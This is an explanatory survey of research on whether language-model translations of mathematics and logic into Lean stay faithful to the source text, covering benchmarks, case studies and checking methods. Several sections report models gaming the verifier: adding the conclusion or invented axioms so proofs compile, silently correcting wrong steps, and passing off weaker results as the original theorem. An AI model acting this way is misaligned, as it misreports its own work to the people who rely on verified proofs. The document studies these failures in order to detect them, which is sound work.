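The researchers tested four translators trained specifically to write Lean: Goedel (8 billion parameters) and Kimina, StepFun and Herald (7 billion each). They also tested four much larger general models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus. Newer models have since appeared, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to translate mathematics faithfully into Lean and to judge whether a translation is accurate.

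Among the specialized translators, Goedel had the lowest bound on unfaithfulness, followed by StepFun, with Kimina and Herald further behind. Lean refuted fewer of Goedel's translations of sound steps than of any other specialized translator's. On the three harder collections, Goedel was also the only one of the four that produced valid Lean more than 90% of the time, but it silently corrected the most errors. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, all four had high rates of silent correction.

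Goedel's high rate may come partly from how reliably it produces valid Lean. A translator that produces no valid Lean for a wrong step can't silently correct it, and the weaker translators had many failed or unsettled cases. To separate reliability from the tendency to correct errors, one could compare the translators only on wrong steps that the prover settled.

The four general models silently corrected less than the specialized translators and usually produced valid Lean more often, so a translator can be reliable without correcting so much. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had bounds lower than Goedel's on every collection, mainly because they made far fewer silent corrections. More sound steps were proved with Claude's translations than with any other translator's, and more wrong steps were refuted with Gemini's.

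The general models' prompt may have helped, since it told them not to correct mistakes and to expect an error from Lean if a statement was false. Two of its three worked examples contained false claims, including 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365. The researchers describe this prompt only for the general models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the prompt and how much from the models' size or training.

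The researchers repeated the test on the specialized translators with cruder alterations, made by a simple program that changed a number, swapped an operator or, if neither was possible, added or removed a "not". The table shows how much, in percentage points, this changed the share of altered steps that Lean could prove.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
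| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

The ranking of the translators stayed the same, but Goedel's rate rose sharply on the harder problems. The researchers suggest that a strong translator notices crude errors more easily and so corrects more of them. Another possible reason is that the program sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". That would raise the rate for every translator, with the largest increase for the one that fails least often. The researchers don't separate these two effects.

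### Wrong steps that become provable without being corrected

The name "silent correction" is slightly misleading, because the benchmark counts every wrong step whose translation Lean can prove. The researchers print examples in which this happened in quite different ways:

| Altered step | Translator | What Lean received | Why Lean could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator restored the right answer |
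| A line segment is 12 units long (it should be 13) | GPT-5.2 | 12 = 12 | The statement no longer mentions the segment |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | The same equation, for natural numbers | Lean rounds this kind of division down, so both sides are 0 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same equation, which is also a hypothesis | The statement assumes what it has to prove |
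| The third of three equations ends in 32 (it should be 30) | Qwen Plus | Some numbers satisfy all three equations | The new claim is weaker, and true |

Only StepFun corrected the mathematics. Checking whether the hypotheses can all be true would expose Kimina's impossible x, and checking whether the conclusion is among the hypotheses would expose Claude's statement about change. Neither check would flag StepFun's 2 × 54 = 108. Someone has to compare the statement with the text to find that correction.

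A good record on sound steps can also mislead. In the segment example, a translator that wrote 12 = 12 for the wrong length would presumably write 13 = 13 for the right one. Lean would prove both formulas, and the benchmark would count the second as a successful translation, although neither describes a line segment.

The example about change shows a problem with the benchmark itself. The right equation says change equals the amount paid minus the total cost. But unless another hypothesis defines "change", it could be any number, and Lean can refute the right equation as easily as the wrong one. A literal translation of the sound step would then count as error induction. Adding the step's own equation as a hypothesis avoids this, but doing the same for the wrong step makes its equation provable too. VeriCoT's premise generator has the same problem.

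### Whether training is to blame

FaithformBench describes silent correction as a probable side effect of training. Developers build specialized translators largely to supply theorems to automated provers, and a provable statement is useful for that purpose even if it differs from the text. According to the paper, this training conflates translating faithfully with producing something that Lean can prove.

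The evidence about Goedel's training supports this only in part. To build the translator, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Goedel-Prover-V2*) began with 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4 and the reasoning behind them. They then trained their own model in several rounds, keeping a translation for the next round only if it passed Lean's syntax check and a language model judged that it preserved the meaning. They do not describe any requirement that a prover be able to prove the translation.

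Human reviewers found faulty translations in more than 80% of a sample of unsolved problems from an older collection. Someone training a prover would therefore be right to suspect the translation when a proof fails. In a checker, though, the proof might fail because the original reasoning is wrong, which is the error the checker is meant to find.

Other parts of the training could also lead a translator to correct errors:

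- Lin and colleagues trained the translator on existing mathematical problems. If nearly all of these were correct, the model had few chances to learn to preserve a mistake.
- The translator reasons before it writes the Lean statement, so it may work out the right answer and use that. Goedel's higher rate with crude alterations fits this explanation.
- The model that judged meaning may have accepted translations that quietly fixed a slip in the text.

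The software around a translator can also lead it to correct errors, as happened with the missing transposes in LeanSide's student proofs. Guo and colleagues trace 12 unfaithful translations to small errors of this kind. Without the transpose, the dimensions of the two matrices don't match, so Lean rejects their product before anyone tries to prove anything. LeanSide's translator revised its code until Lean accepted it, and this repaired the student's mistake, even though the translator was prompted to preserve the student's meaning when the step was wrong.

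In those cases, the translator corrected the error because the statement had to be valid Lean, not because it had to be provable. However many false statements a translator was trained on, it could still make this correction if the system rejected every other answer. Letting the translator report that a step has no valid translation would help, because the system could then show the student the mismatched dimensions.

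To test the training explanation directly, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same problems. One copy would learn only from translations that a prover had proved, and another from all translations that passed the existing checks. If the explanation is right, the first copy should silently correct more errors than the second. A third copy could also learn from wrong steps paired with translations that keep the mistake, a remedy the benchmark's designers propose. Training a copy without the written reasoning would show whether working out the answer contributes to the problem.

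Each comparison would also have to count refuted translations of sound steps, because a model that learned to produce false statements more often would silently correct fewer errors without becoming more faithful. A simpler experiment would need no training. Researchers could pair altered steps with corrected translations, show the pairs to the model that judges meaning, and count how many it accepts.

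### What the benchmark cannot detect

FaithformBench tests only whether a translation keeps a sound step sound and a wrong step wrong. A translator that turned every sound step into 1 = 1 and every wrong step into 1 = 2 would get a perfect score, even though its formulas would have nothing to do with the text. The test can also miss smaller changes in meaning. If a translator turns the correct claim x > −2 into x > −3 and the wrong claim x < −2 into x < −5, Lean proves the first translation and refutes the second, as it should for faithful translations.

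The result also depends on the prover. Unsettled statements lower the score, so a translator could look more faithful because its statements are too hard for a small model to prove or refute in two attempts. A stronger prover might find silent corrections that this one missed.

GPT-5.2 inserted the artificial errors into correct solutions, with instructions to keep each change small and plausible. Real mistakes may be vaguer or may affect several steps at once, and a translator might preserve them more or less often. LeanSide's results suggest that the problem also occurs with real mistakes, but those results come from a single course. Neither test measures how often a translator would correct a misread refund rule or a wrong claim about a tax statute.

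## When the model writes the axioms for its own proof

FaithformBench tests translations of mathematics, where Lean's library already defines most of the terms. A puzzle about a student club or the Olympics has no such library, so the translator has to declare every object, property and premise itself. If the same model also writes the proof, it can add any axiom the proof needs. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests how often this happens by having GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write both the Lean axioms and the proofs for 303 logic problems stated in English.

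### Why Lean accepts an invented axiom

Suppose Dana returned her kettle in time, and nobody has mentioned a receipt. A model could write this:

```
axiom Item : Type
axiom kettle : Item
axiom InTime : Item → Prop
axiom Receipt : Item → Prop
axiom Refund : Item → Prop

axiom fact : InTime kettle
axiom rule : ∀ x, InTime x ∧ Receipt x → Refund x
axiom extra : Refund kettle

theorem goal : Refund kettle := extra
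```

The first five lines introduce the vocabulary. The axioms `fact` and `rule` translate the text, and they do not entail a refund. The model invented `extra`, which is the conclusion itself, and the proof just cites it. Lean accepts the proof because the theorem does follow from the axioms. It has no way to distinguish `extra` from `rule`, since the file declares both as axioms and Lean never receives the English text. (VeriCoT's premise generator can make the same move.)

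### Four classes of unfaithful translation

Kim and colleagues sort translation errors into four classes. They took the eight kinds of mistranslation from earlier studies, one of which analyzed 604,000 wrong translations by students, and added the other five errors themselves. The examples here are about the shop.

| Class | Error | Text | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective | If Dana has a receipt, she gets a refund | Dana has a receipt and gets a refund |
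| | Wrong negation | The kettle was not on sale | The kettle was on sale |
| | Wrong quantifier | Every kettle has a warranty | Some kettle has a warranty |
| | Wrong direction | Anyone with a receipt gets a refund | Anyone who gets a refund has a receipt |
| | Wrong scope | If any kettle is faulty, the shop closes | If all kettles are faulty, the shop closes |
| | Wrong predicate | Dana likes the kettle | Dana loves the kettle |
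| | Wrong entity | Dana has a receipt | Omar has a receipt |
| | Wrong argument order | Dana paid Omar | Omar paid Dana |
| Fabrication | Fabricated axiom | – | The shop refunds all kettles |
| | Conclusion as axiom | – | Dana gets a refund (the claim to prove) |
| Omission | Missing axiom | Sale items get no refund | – |
| | Dropped antecedent | Items with a receipt get a refund | All items get a refund |
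| Contradiction | Induced contradiction | Dana has a receipt | Dana has a receipt, and she has no receipt |

Many of these errors make a proof harder to find. Kim and colleagues use the term *formalization gaming* only for errors that "functionally enable proof compilation that a faithful formalization would not have achieved".

This definition depends on the outcome, not on whether the model intended to cheat. An accidental error counts as gaming if it makes an unprovable conclusion provable, but an invented axiom doesn't count if the proof didn't need it. A translator that changes the wrong equation 2 × 54 = 118 to 2 × 54 = 108 is also gaming in this sense. But applying the definition requires knowing what a faithful translation could have proved, and people may disagree about that.

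### One pass or two stages

Of the 303 problems, 203 came from FOLIO, where a conclusion can be true, false or uncertain given the premises. The other 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, whose yes-or-no questions take three to five inference steps. Kim and colleagues ran every design three times. When Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could revise the code, making up to three attempts in total.

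| Design | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Free choice | Translate the problem, then prove the conclusion, refute it, or answer "uncertain" |
| Assigned answer | Work on each problem twice, once to prove the conclusion and once to refute it, or report failure |
| Assigned answer with a hint | The same, after a warning that a literal translation might not be enough |
| Two stages | Write the axioms and the theorem first, then supply the proof in a separate step without changing them |

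The hint was meant to induce the models to translate unfaithfully. The prompt with the hint also left out the worked example of reporting failure, though it still allowed the models to report failure.

Running each problem in both directions tests whether the translations are faithful. If a model proves both the conclusion and its negation, either at least one translation is unfaithful or the problem's own premises conflict. Kim and colleagues looked for these contradictory proofs, for proofs of wrong answers, and for axioms that changed between the two stages. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the suspicious translations with the English text.

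### In one pass, models usually reported failure

In the three one-pass designs, between about 87% and more than 99% of the outputs compiled, meaning Lean accepted the code. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 produced successful proofs only 10–15% of the time when it did the whole task. The two figures measure different things, because a file that declares some axioms and proves nothing also compiles. The prompt's example of an "uncertain" answer was such a file.

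When the models could choose their answer, they chose "uncertain" on 27–43% of the problems. When they answered true or false, they were right 94–98% of the time. When they had to prove an assigned answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of the outputs that compiled, which is the correct response when the assigned answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of systematic gaming in one pass.

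The judge assessed 124 wrong answers from these designs and found the translation faithful in 95 of them. The paper's counts over all runs add up to 290 wrong answers, so the 124 probably leave out repeats. The count of 95 is suspicious, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer. In each case, either the official answer was wrong, the premises contradicted one another, a sentence was ambiguous, or the judge missed an error.

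Contradictory premises explain some of these cases. In one FOLIO story, James works in the lab, and the next premise states that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. A prover can then derive any claim about James from a faithful translation. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label. When these eight are excluded, GPT-5 proved both answers to four FOLIO problems with the hint and to none without it. DeepSeek-R1 did so for none in either design.

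The hint does seem to have had some effect. The judge found unfaithful translations in 17 of the 49 wrong answers it assessed with the hint, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two designs. Among problems where a model proved both answers, the judge found 13 fabrications in proofs of the wrong answer with the hint and 4 without it. These numbers are small, and a model could reasonably take the hint as permission to add background knowledge. Adding unstated common knowledge was the most frequent error, accounting for 11 of the 29 unfaithful translations, and only two assumed the conclusion.

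### With two stages, GPT-5 added axioms

Fixing the axioms before the proof should prevent a model from adjusting them to fit the proof. In this experiment, though, the model was only instructed not to change them. It had to return the complete file in the second stage, so it could still change any line.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and the judge classified the other 105:

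| What GPT-5 added | Runs |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the text does not state | 17 |
| Claims with no basis in the text or common knowledge | 13 |
| Axioms that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Other unfaithful changes | 2 |
| Acceptable additions | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to add axioms as a fallback, after it has failed to find a proof. It added axioms on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not in others. On those 73 problems, the runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one.

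The design pushed the model in this direction. In the first stage, the model writes the conclusion as a theorem without deciding whether it is true. If FOLIO's labels are right, a faithful version of that theorem has no proof in 131 of the 203 problems, because the conclusion is false or uncertain. The second prompt still asked for complete code with a proof, and its only example was a success. It allowed "uncertain" as the final answer, but the model could not send a bad translation back to the first stage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may have caused some of the unfaithfulness. GPT-5 also reversed the theorem in 26 runs, which they treat as a legitimate way to refute a conclusion.

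The two-stage design was also less accurate, getting 59–76% of answers right compared with 70–87% under free choice. Its answers varied more between runs. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 72% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 94% under free choice. One reason is that the translations varied. The sentence "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and a claim about everyone in another.

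### Medals in Tokyo

DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs of the two-stage design, so its wrong answers must come from the first translation. Kim and colleagues show the difference between the models with a FOLIO problem they call Case 177. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the official answer is "true". In simplified form, the models wrote the following, where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof:

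```
-- GPT-5, first stage
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := sorry

-- GPT-5, added in the second stage
axiom extra : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics

-- DeepSeek-R1, first stage
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic := sorry
```

GPT-5 kept the distinction between winning at a place and winning at an event, but no premise connected the two, so its axioms did not entail the conclusion. The proof needed a rule that a country that wins the most medals in a place also wins the most at an event held there. Instead, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the added axiom was not legitimate. A system that checked only Lean's result would have recorded a successful proof.

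DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but it used the reading anyway. The proof succeeded, DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", and the judge did not flag a problem.

Kim and colleagues classify this as an omission, because the actual premise is missing from the axioms. One could defend the translation, since most people would take "won the most medals in Tokyo" to be about the Games. The missing rule is also hard to state correctly. Tokyo hosted the 1964 Olympics too, so a rule about any event held there would imply that the United States won the most medals at those Games as well. Whether or not DeepSeek-R1's reading is acceptable, the only real inference in the problem happened during translation, and Lean did not check it.

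### A design by Max

In Case 41, also from FOLIO, the conclusion is about "a design by Max", meaning one that he created. DeepSeek-R1, working in one pass with a free choice, translated the relation as `Adores`. In its reasoning, it explicitly interpreted the phrase as "designs adored by Max" and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it then answered "true". The official answer is "false".

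The judge had both the English text and the Lean code, which contained the word `Adores`, but still missed the change. The mistranslation was noticed because the answer was wrong. If it had led to the official answer, none of the three warning signs would have appeared.

### How far the evidence goes

The main limit on the finding about one-pass generation is that Kim and colleagues mostly examined outputs that showed a warning sign. They also sampled some right answers but give no error rate for them, and they note that unfaithful translations may have gone undetected among those answers. The comparison with the two-stage design is also uneven, because a program compared the axioms with their earlier version in every two-stage run, while a one-pass output has no earlier version. GPT-5 could have assumed the conclusion in one pass and reached the right answer without anyone noticing.

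The judge's errors add to the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had missed six errors and wrongly flagged translations that were logically equivalent to the text. For the FOLIO problems, they used the data set's own formulas as the reference for this check, and those formulas are often wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same part of FOLIO by hand, found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of its entries, and judged 17.8% of the entries ambiguous. An entry is either a single conclusion or a whole set of premises, and a set counts as incorrect if even one of its sentences is wrong.

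They also corrected 17 of the official answers, while Kim and colleagues had excluded only one problem for a wrong label. Under free choice, each model gave about seven wrong true-or-false answers per run on FOLIO. Wrong labels could account for many of these, and the models would then look even more careful than the paper reports.

Some data repairs can introduce the problem Kim and colleagues were looking for. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a cleaned version of FOLIO in which language models revised faulty formulas until a solver produced the expected answer. If the expected answer is wrong, this procedure alters a translation so that the solver produces the wrong answer.

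The line between background knowledge and fabrication is also unclear. In the FOLIO problem that Kim and colleagues excluded for its label, the text says that Beijing is in northern China, and the question is whether it is in southern China. They argue that the answer should be "false" instead of "uncertain". Unless the text also says that no city is in both, a proof needs that fact as an extra axiom, which would count as fabricated world knowledge under their judge's instructions. Brunello and colleagues handled such cases by recording the required background knowledge as a separate formula, so that readers can see what the answer depends on.

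Finally, the study covers two models from 2025, and the experiment didn't reward either one for getting a proof accepted. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a prover trained with Lean's verdict as its main reward did produce fake proofs that compiled. *QED* (2026) reports that models writing proofs in ordinary language sometimes strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem.

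### What comparing the axioms can catch

Comparing the two stages catches any axiom that a model adds, removes or rewrites after the translation. The comparison is mechanical, so it doesn't depend on a judge noticing the change. It found all 107 runs in which GPT-5 added axioms. Someone still has to decide whether each addition is acceptable, because a program cannot distinguish a harmless fact about geography from an invented rule.

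A system can also prevent such changes instead of looking for them afterward. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the model writes only the body of the proof, and the surrounding program controls every declaration. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a stricter inspection, in which a program checks that the statement is unchanged, rejects new axioms and unfinished proofs, recompiles the file in a clean directory, and lists the assumptions the proof relies on.

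These systems work on mathematics, where a new axiom is almost always suspect. In a logic puzzle the premises are axioms, so the program would have to allow exactly the axioms from the first stage. Another solution is to write the premises as hypotheses of the theorem, as Safe does with the steps it checks, and ban new axioms altogether.

A model can also put its assumptions in the lemmas, the smaller theorems used to build a long proof. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes an agent whose proof file grew to thousands of lines. Nearly every lemma derived its conclusion from a hypothesis that the agent renamed and repackaged for about 150 rounds but never proved. The theorem therefore remained unproved, even though each lemma could be valid.

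If the axioms cannot change, the prover needs another way to report that they are insufficient. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), a failed attempt returns a diagnosis, such as a missing hypothesis. Wang and colleagues likewise let FaithSieve return from the proof to the translation once it has confirmed that the problem is in the statement. In Case 177, a useful diagnosis would have been that no premise connects winning in Tokyo with winning at the Games. A person could then have decided whether to add one.

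None of this helps if the first translation is wrong, because the two versions then match. In the two-stage design, DeepSeek-R1 proved 111 wrong answers, nearly as many as GPT-5, which proved 127, although DeepSeek-R1 had changed the axioms in only two runs. Some of the 111 may reflect wrong labels, and Kim and colleagues don't count how many came from mistranslations.

Checking whether the conclusion was already among the axioms would have flagged DeepSeek-R1's translation in Case 177. A match doesn't prove an error, since a text may state its conclusion outright, but it gives a person a reason to look. Case 41 would pass this test, because no check on the formulas alone can show that the text was about who made the design.

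## How to test whether a formal statement says what the text says

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to the paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force can drive a fluid that starts at rest to unbounded speeds in finite time. An internal system found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

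*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and reported that the arguments differ. The researchers accept that Lean has proved the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that Lean checked a different proof of the same theorem, so the check doesn't show that the steps in the paper are right.

### Two proofs of one theorem

One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5, so its bound is weaker. Both arguments sum infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid, which shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and 1/|k|⁴ in the code. Such a sum is finite when the exponent exceeds 2, so the paper's bound seems to be right as well, but a reader has to work that out by hand because the Lean theorem doesn't establish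 it. The Lean version of a second bound, which involves the fluid's pressure, contains an extra quantity and uses a different method.

These differences are unsurprising if the goal is to prove a given theorem in Lean, since any valid proof achieves it. A model can then replace the written proof or silently correct it. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

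### The least element of an empty set

A definition in Lean's library can also change a statement's meaning in translation. For example, `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, but returns 0 if the set is empty.

Suppose a text defines n as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as a natural number. The text then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because every number is the sum of itself and 0. In simplified form, the translation in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* looks like this:

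```
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem step : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The set in the first line is empty, so n₀ is 0 and r is 1. The theorem then amounts to 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true, and Lean accepts the proof. But the formal theorem isn't the claim in the text. The text falsely presupposes that n exists, and the translation has replaced this presupposition with a default value.

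A translator could prevent this by adding the claim that the set has a member, which Lean could refute here. But the general version of the example replaces x + y = n with a polynomial equation in many unknowns, and no program can always decide whether such an equation has a solution in natural numbers. Deciding whether some n leaves it without a solution is harder still. The researchers conclude that no AI system can always determine whether a text like this has a faithful translation.

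This result does limited damage to a checker, because a checker doesn't have to decide every case. It could require a proof that n exists and report "inconclusive" if it finds none. Some sound texts would then fail, but this mistranslation would not pass. The practical difficulty is noticing that the words "the least" imply that n exists.

### Four checks on a handbook of formulas

Several groups have built tests for faithfulness. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combined four of them while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. Of its 8,833 numbered equations, they have so far stated 1,326 in Lean, and 641 have passed the checks:

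- **Reading.** A model compares the Lean statement with the original.
- **Back-translation.** One model puts the Lean statement into English, working only from the code with its comments removed. Another compares this English version with the original.
- **Numerical evaluation.** A program calculates both sides of a formula at sample points.
- **Vacuity.** Once the statement has a proof, a program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict one another.

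A statement that fails any check is not accepted automatically. The table compares the combined checks with a single reading by GPT-5.5 on the handbook and two other collections, ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) and Beyond Compilation (graduate level). It shows how many wrong statements were accepted, out of all those labeled wrong.

| | Handbook | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
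| Wrong statements accepted: GPT-5.5 | 28 of 289 | 10 of 106 | 26 of 204 |
| Wrong statements accepted: four checks | 5 of 289 | 3 of 106 | 14 of 204 |
| Share of accepted statements that were wrong: GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Share of accepted statements that were wrong: four checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 | 17.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| Correct statements flagged: four checks | 45.1% | 38.4% | 14.7% |

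The combination let through fewer errors but flagged nearly half of the correct statements from the handbook. Strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement. LeanScorer, which has a model judge each part of a statement, flagged 54.4% of the correct handbook statements, yet 10.8% of the statements it accepted were wrong. The handbook results may overstate how well Mei and Douglas's checks work, because they developed the checks on the same material. But when experts reviewed the apparent false alarms on Beyond Compilation, they found 61 defective statements labeled correct in the collection and judged only 35 alarms to be false.

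In one case, every model that read the Lean statement accepted it, and only the vacuity check found the error. The handbook describes the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral in the upper right quarter of the complex plane, listed by their distance from 0, but the Lean statement listed them from left to right. Some of these zeros lie closer and closer to the vertical axis. However far left a zero lies, another lies farther left, so no zero can come first in the list. The hypotheses therefore contradicted one another, and the proof was vacuous.

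The numerical check caught a different kind of error. A text in Beyond Compilation stated a bound which, for the function eᶻ, implies that |z| ≤ C|z|² for some fixed number C. If z is 1/1,000, C must be at least 1,000, and smaller values of z need a larger C, so no fixed C works. The Lean translation was faithful to this incorrect text. The check found the error because it tested whether the statement was true, not whether it matched the text.

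When a formula translated from a published handbook is false, the translation is usually wrong, but a model's chain of thought may well contain false steps. If a step states that 2 × 54 = 118, a faithful translation fails a numerical check, while one that silently corrects the error passes. A numerical check therefore can't replace comparing the formal statement with the text.

The numerical check can also miss errors in a formula's domain. If the text states a formula for all x > 0 and the Lean version covers only x > 1, every sample point will pass. If the Lean version states that x/x = 1 for all real x, it is wrong only at x = 0, because Lean defines 0/0 as 0. Random samples will probably never include that point.

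Back-translation can fail in a different way, because a model may translate `sInf` as "the least number", which matches the original text but hides the default value. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* objects more generally that someone must also check whether the English version is faithful to the Lean code, which is the original problem in reverse.

### Testing a statement by its consequences

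Another approach is to ask what a statement implies. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. Two possible translations of its conclusion differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

```
A: ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
C: ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

A is correct because it states that f is at least as large at some point x as at every other point. C states only that for every point y there is some point where f is at least as large, which is always true because y itself is such a point. Lean can prove both, so a successful proof doesn't show which one the translator wrote.

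In one method, a language model writes probes, which are statements that the original text should or should not imply, or that should imply the original. It gets the ideas for some of them by comparing the text with an altered version, such as one with a condition removed. A prover then tests whether the formal translation has the same logical relations to the probes as the original should have. Testing both directions helps because a translation that is too strong still implies everything the original does. A probe can expose such a translation if it implies the original but not the translation, or if the translation implies it but the original should not.

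Mohammad and Sheikh tested the probes on 2,183 pairs of texts and Lean statements, most of which they had made unfaithful by applying fixed rules. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the probes detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a model judge and 58.9% for back-translation. The probes target the same kinds of error the rules produced, which probably helped. But on 384 translations that a model had written, the probes also agreed with experts more closely than the judge did.

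The paper gives a bound on how many probes are enough:

k ≥ (1/α) × ln(1/δ)

Here k is the number of probes, α is the chance that a single probe exposes the error, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. Each probe misses the error with probability at most 1 − α. If the probes are independent, all k miss it with probability at most (1 − α)ᵏ, which is never more than e^(−αk). Setting e^(−αk) equal to δ gives the bound. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at 0.62 for quantifier errors and 0.31 for type errors, such as using the wrong kind of number. For a 99% chance of detection, the formula requires 8 probes for quantifier errors and 15 for type errors.

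The bound assumes that the prover settles every probe, but the paper's prover ran out of time on about 7% of the ones it could have proved. The paper accounts for this by adding 0.07 per probe to the overall chance of failure. With 15 probes that adds 1.05, which puts the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing. This is too pessimistic, since one timeout doesn't stop the other probes from working. If timeouts happen at random, they lower α from 0.31 to about 0.29, and 16 probes are enough.

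The estimate of α is a bigger problem because the bound requires a minimum that holds for the translation being tested, while 0.31 describes type errors in general. Some of these errors may be easy to detect, and there may be others that no probe can detect. In the experiment, the method detected only 66% of type errors.

When two statements are both true, a better prover makes the method less able to distinguish them. Lean can prove "if C, then A" by proving A and ignoring C, because A is itself a theorem. In this sense any two proved theorems imply each other, even if they are about different subjects. A perfect prover would therefore find A and C equivalent, and no probe could distinguish them. The bound assumes a prover that never fails, but with such a prover α would be 0 for this error. The method can catch C only when the prover fails to find an independent proof of a probe within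 its 30-second limit.

Mohammad and Sheikh also describe shifts of convention, which change what a statement is about without changing the result of any probe. Suppose a shop's policy promises a refund in cash and the translator takes `refund` to mean store credit. The same inferences follow from the formulas with either meaning, so testing inferences can't detect the change.

The paper's own example is less convincing. The text states that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if only the neutral element maps to the neutral element, no two elements have the same image. The translation was about monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. The claim is false for monoids. For example, take the natural numbers under addition, and map 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, where 0 and 1 combine by taking the larger. Only 0 maps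 to 0, yet 1 and 2 have the same image. The probes found no difference between the text and the translation, which the paper wrongly explains by saying that the statement doesn't use the extra properties of groups. A better probe could have exposed the error, and a separate test, which compares the types in the translation with those expected from the text, did flag it.

### Translating the same requirement five times

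These tests assume that the text has one clear meaning. VERIMED, the system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, looks for ambiguous sentences. Amazon's service decides whether to trust a translation by comparing the output of three models, while VERIMED treats disagreement between translations as a sign that the text needs rewriting.

The researchers applied it to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output vary. Z3 then compared the translations in pairs, searching for a case where one is true and the other is false. If no such case exists, the two are equivalent.

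One requirement is to keep the temperature of the dialysis fluid "within 33 to 40°C". Some translations included the endpoints and others did not, so Z3 returned 33°C as a case where they differed. Two other requirements both apply at exactly 200 mL/min, because one sets the limit for detecting air at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other sets it at 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min".

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. The model then used the cases of disagreement to rewrite all 12 until the five translations of each one agreed. This agreement shows only that the model translates the new wording consistently. The new text assigns a flow of exactly 200 to the lower range, and an engineer still has to confirm that the machine should do this.

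Rewriting can also remove content. One of the 12 requirements was for a pump to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The clarified version requires "exactly the set rate" and omits the volume, so the translations now agree on a requirement that differs from the original. VERIMED shows the clarified text to the user, who would have to notice the omission.

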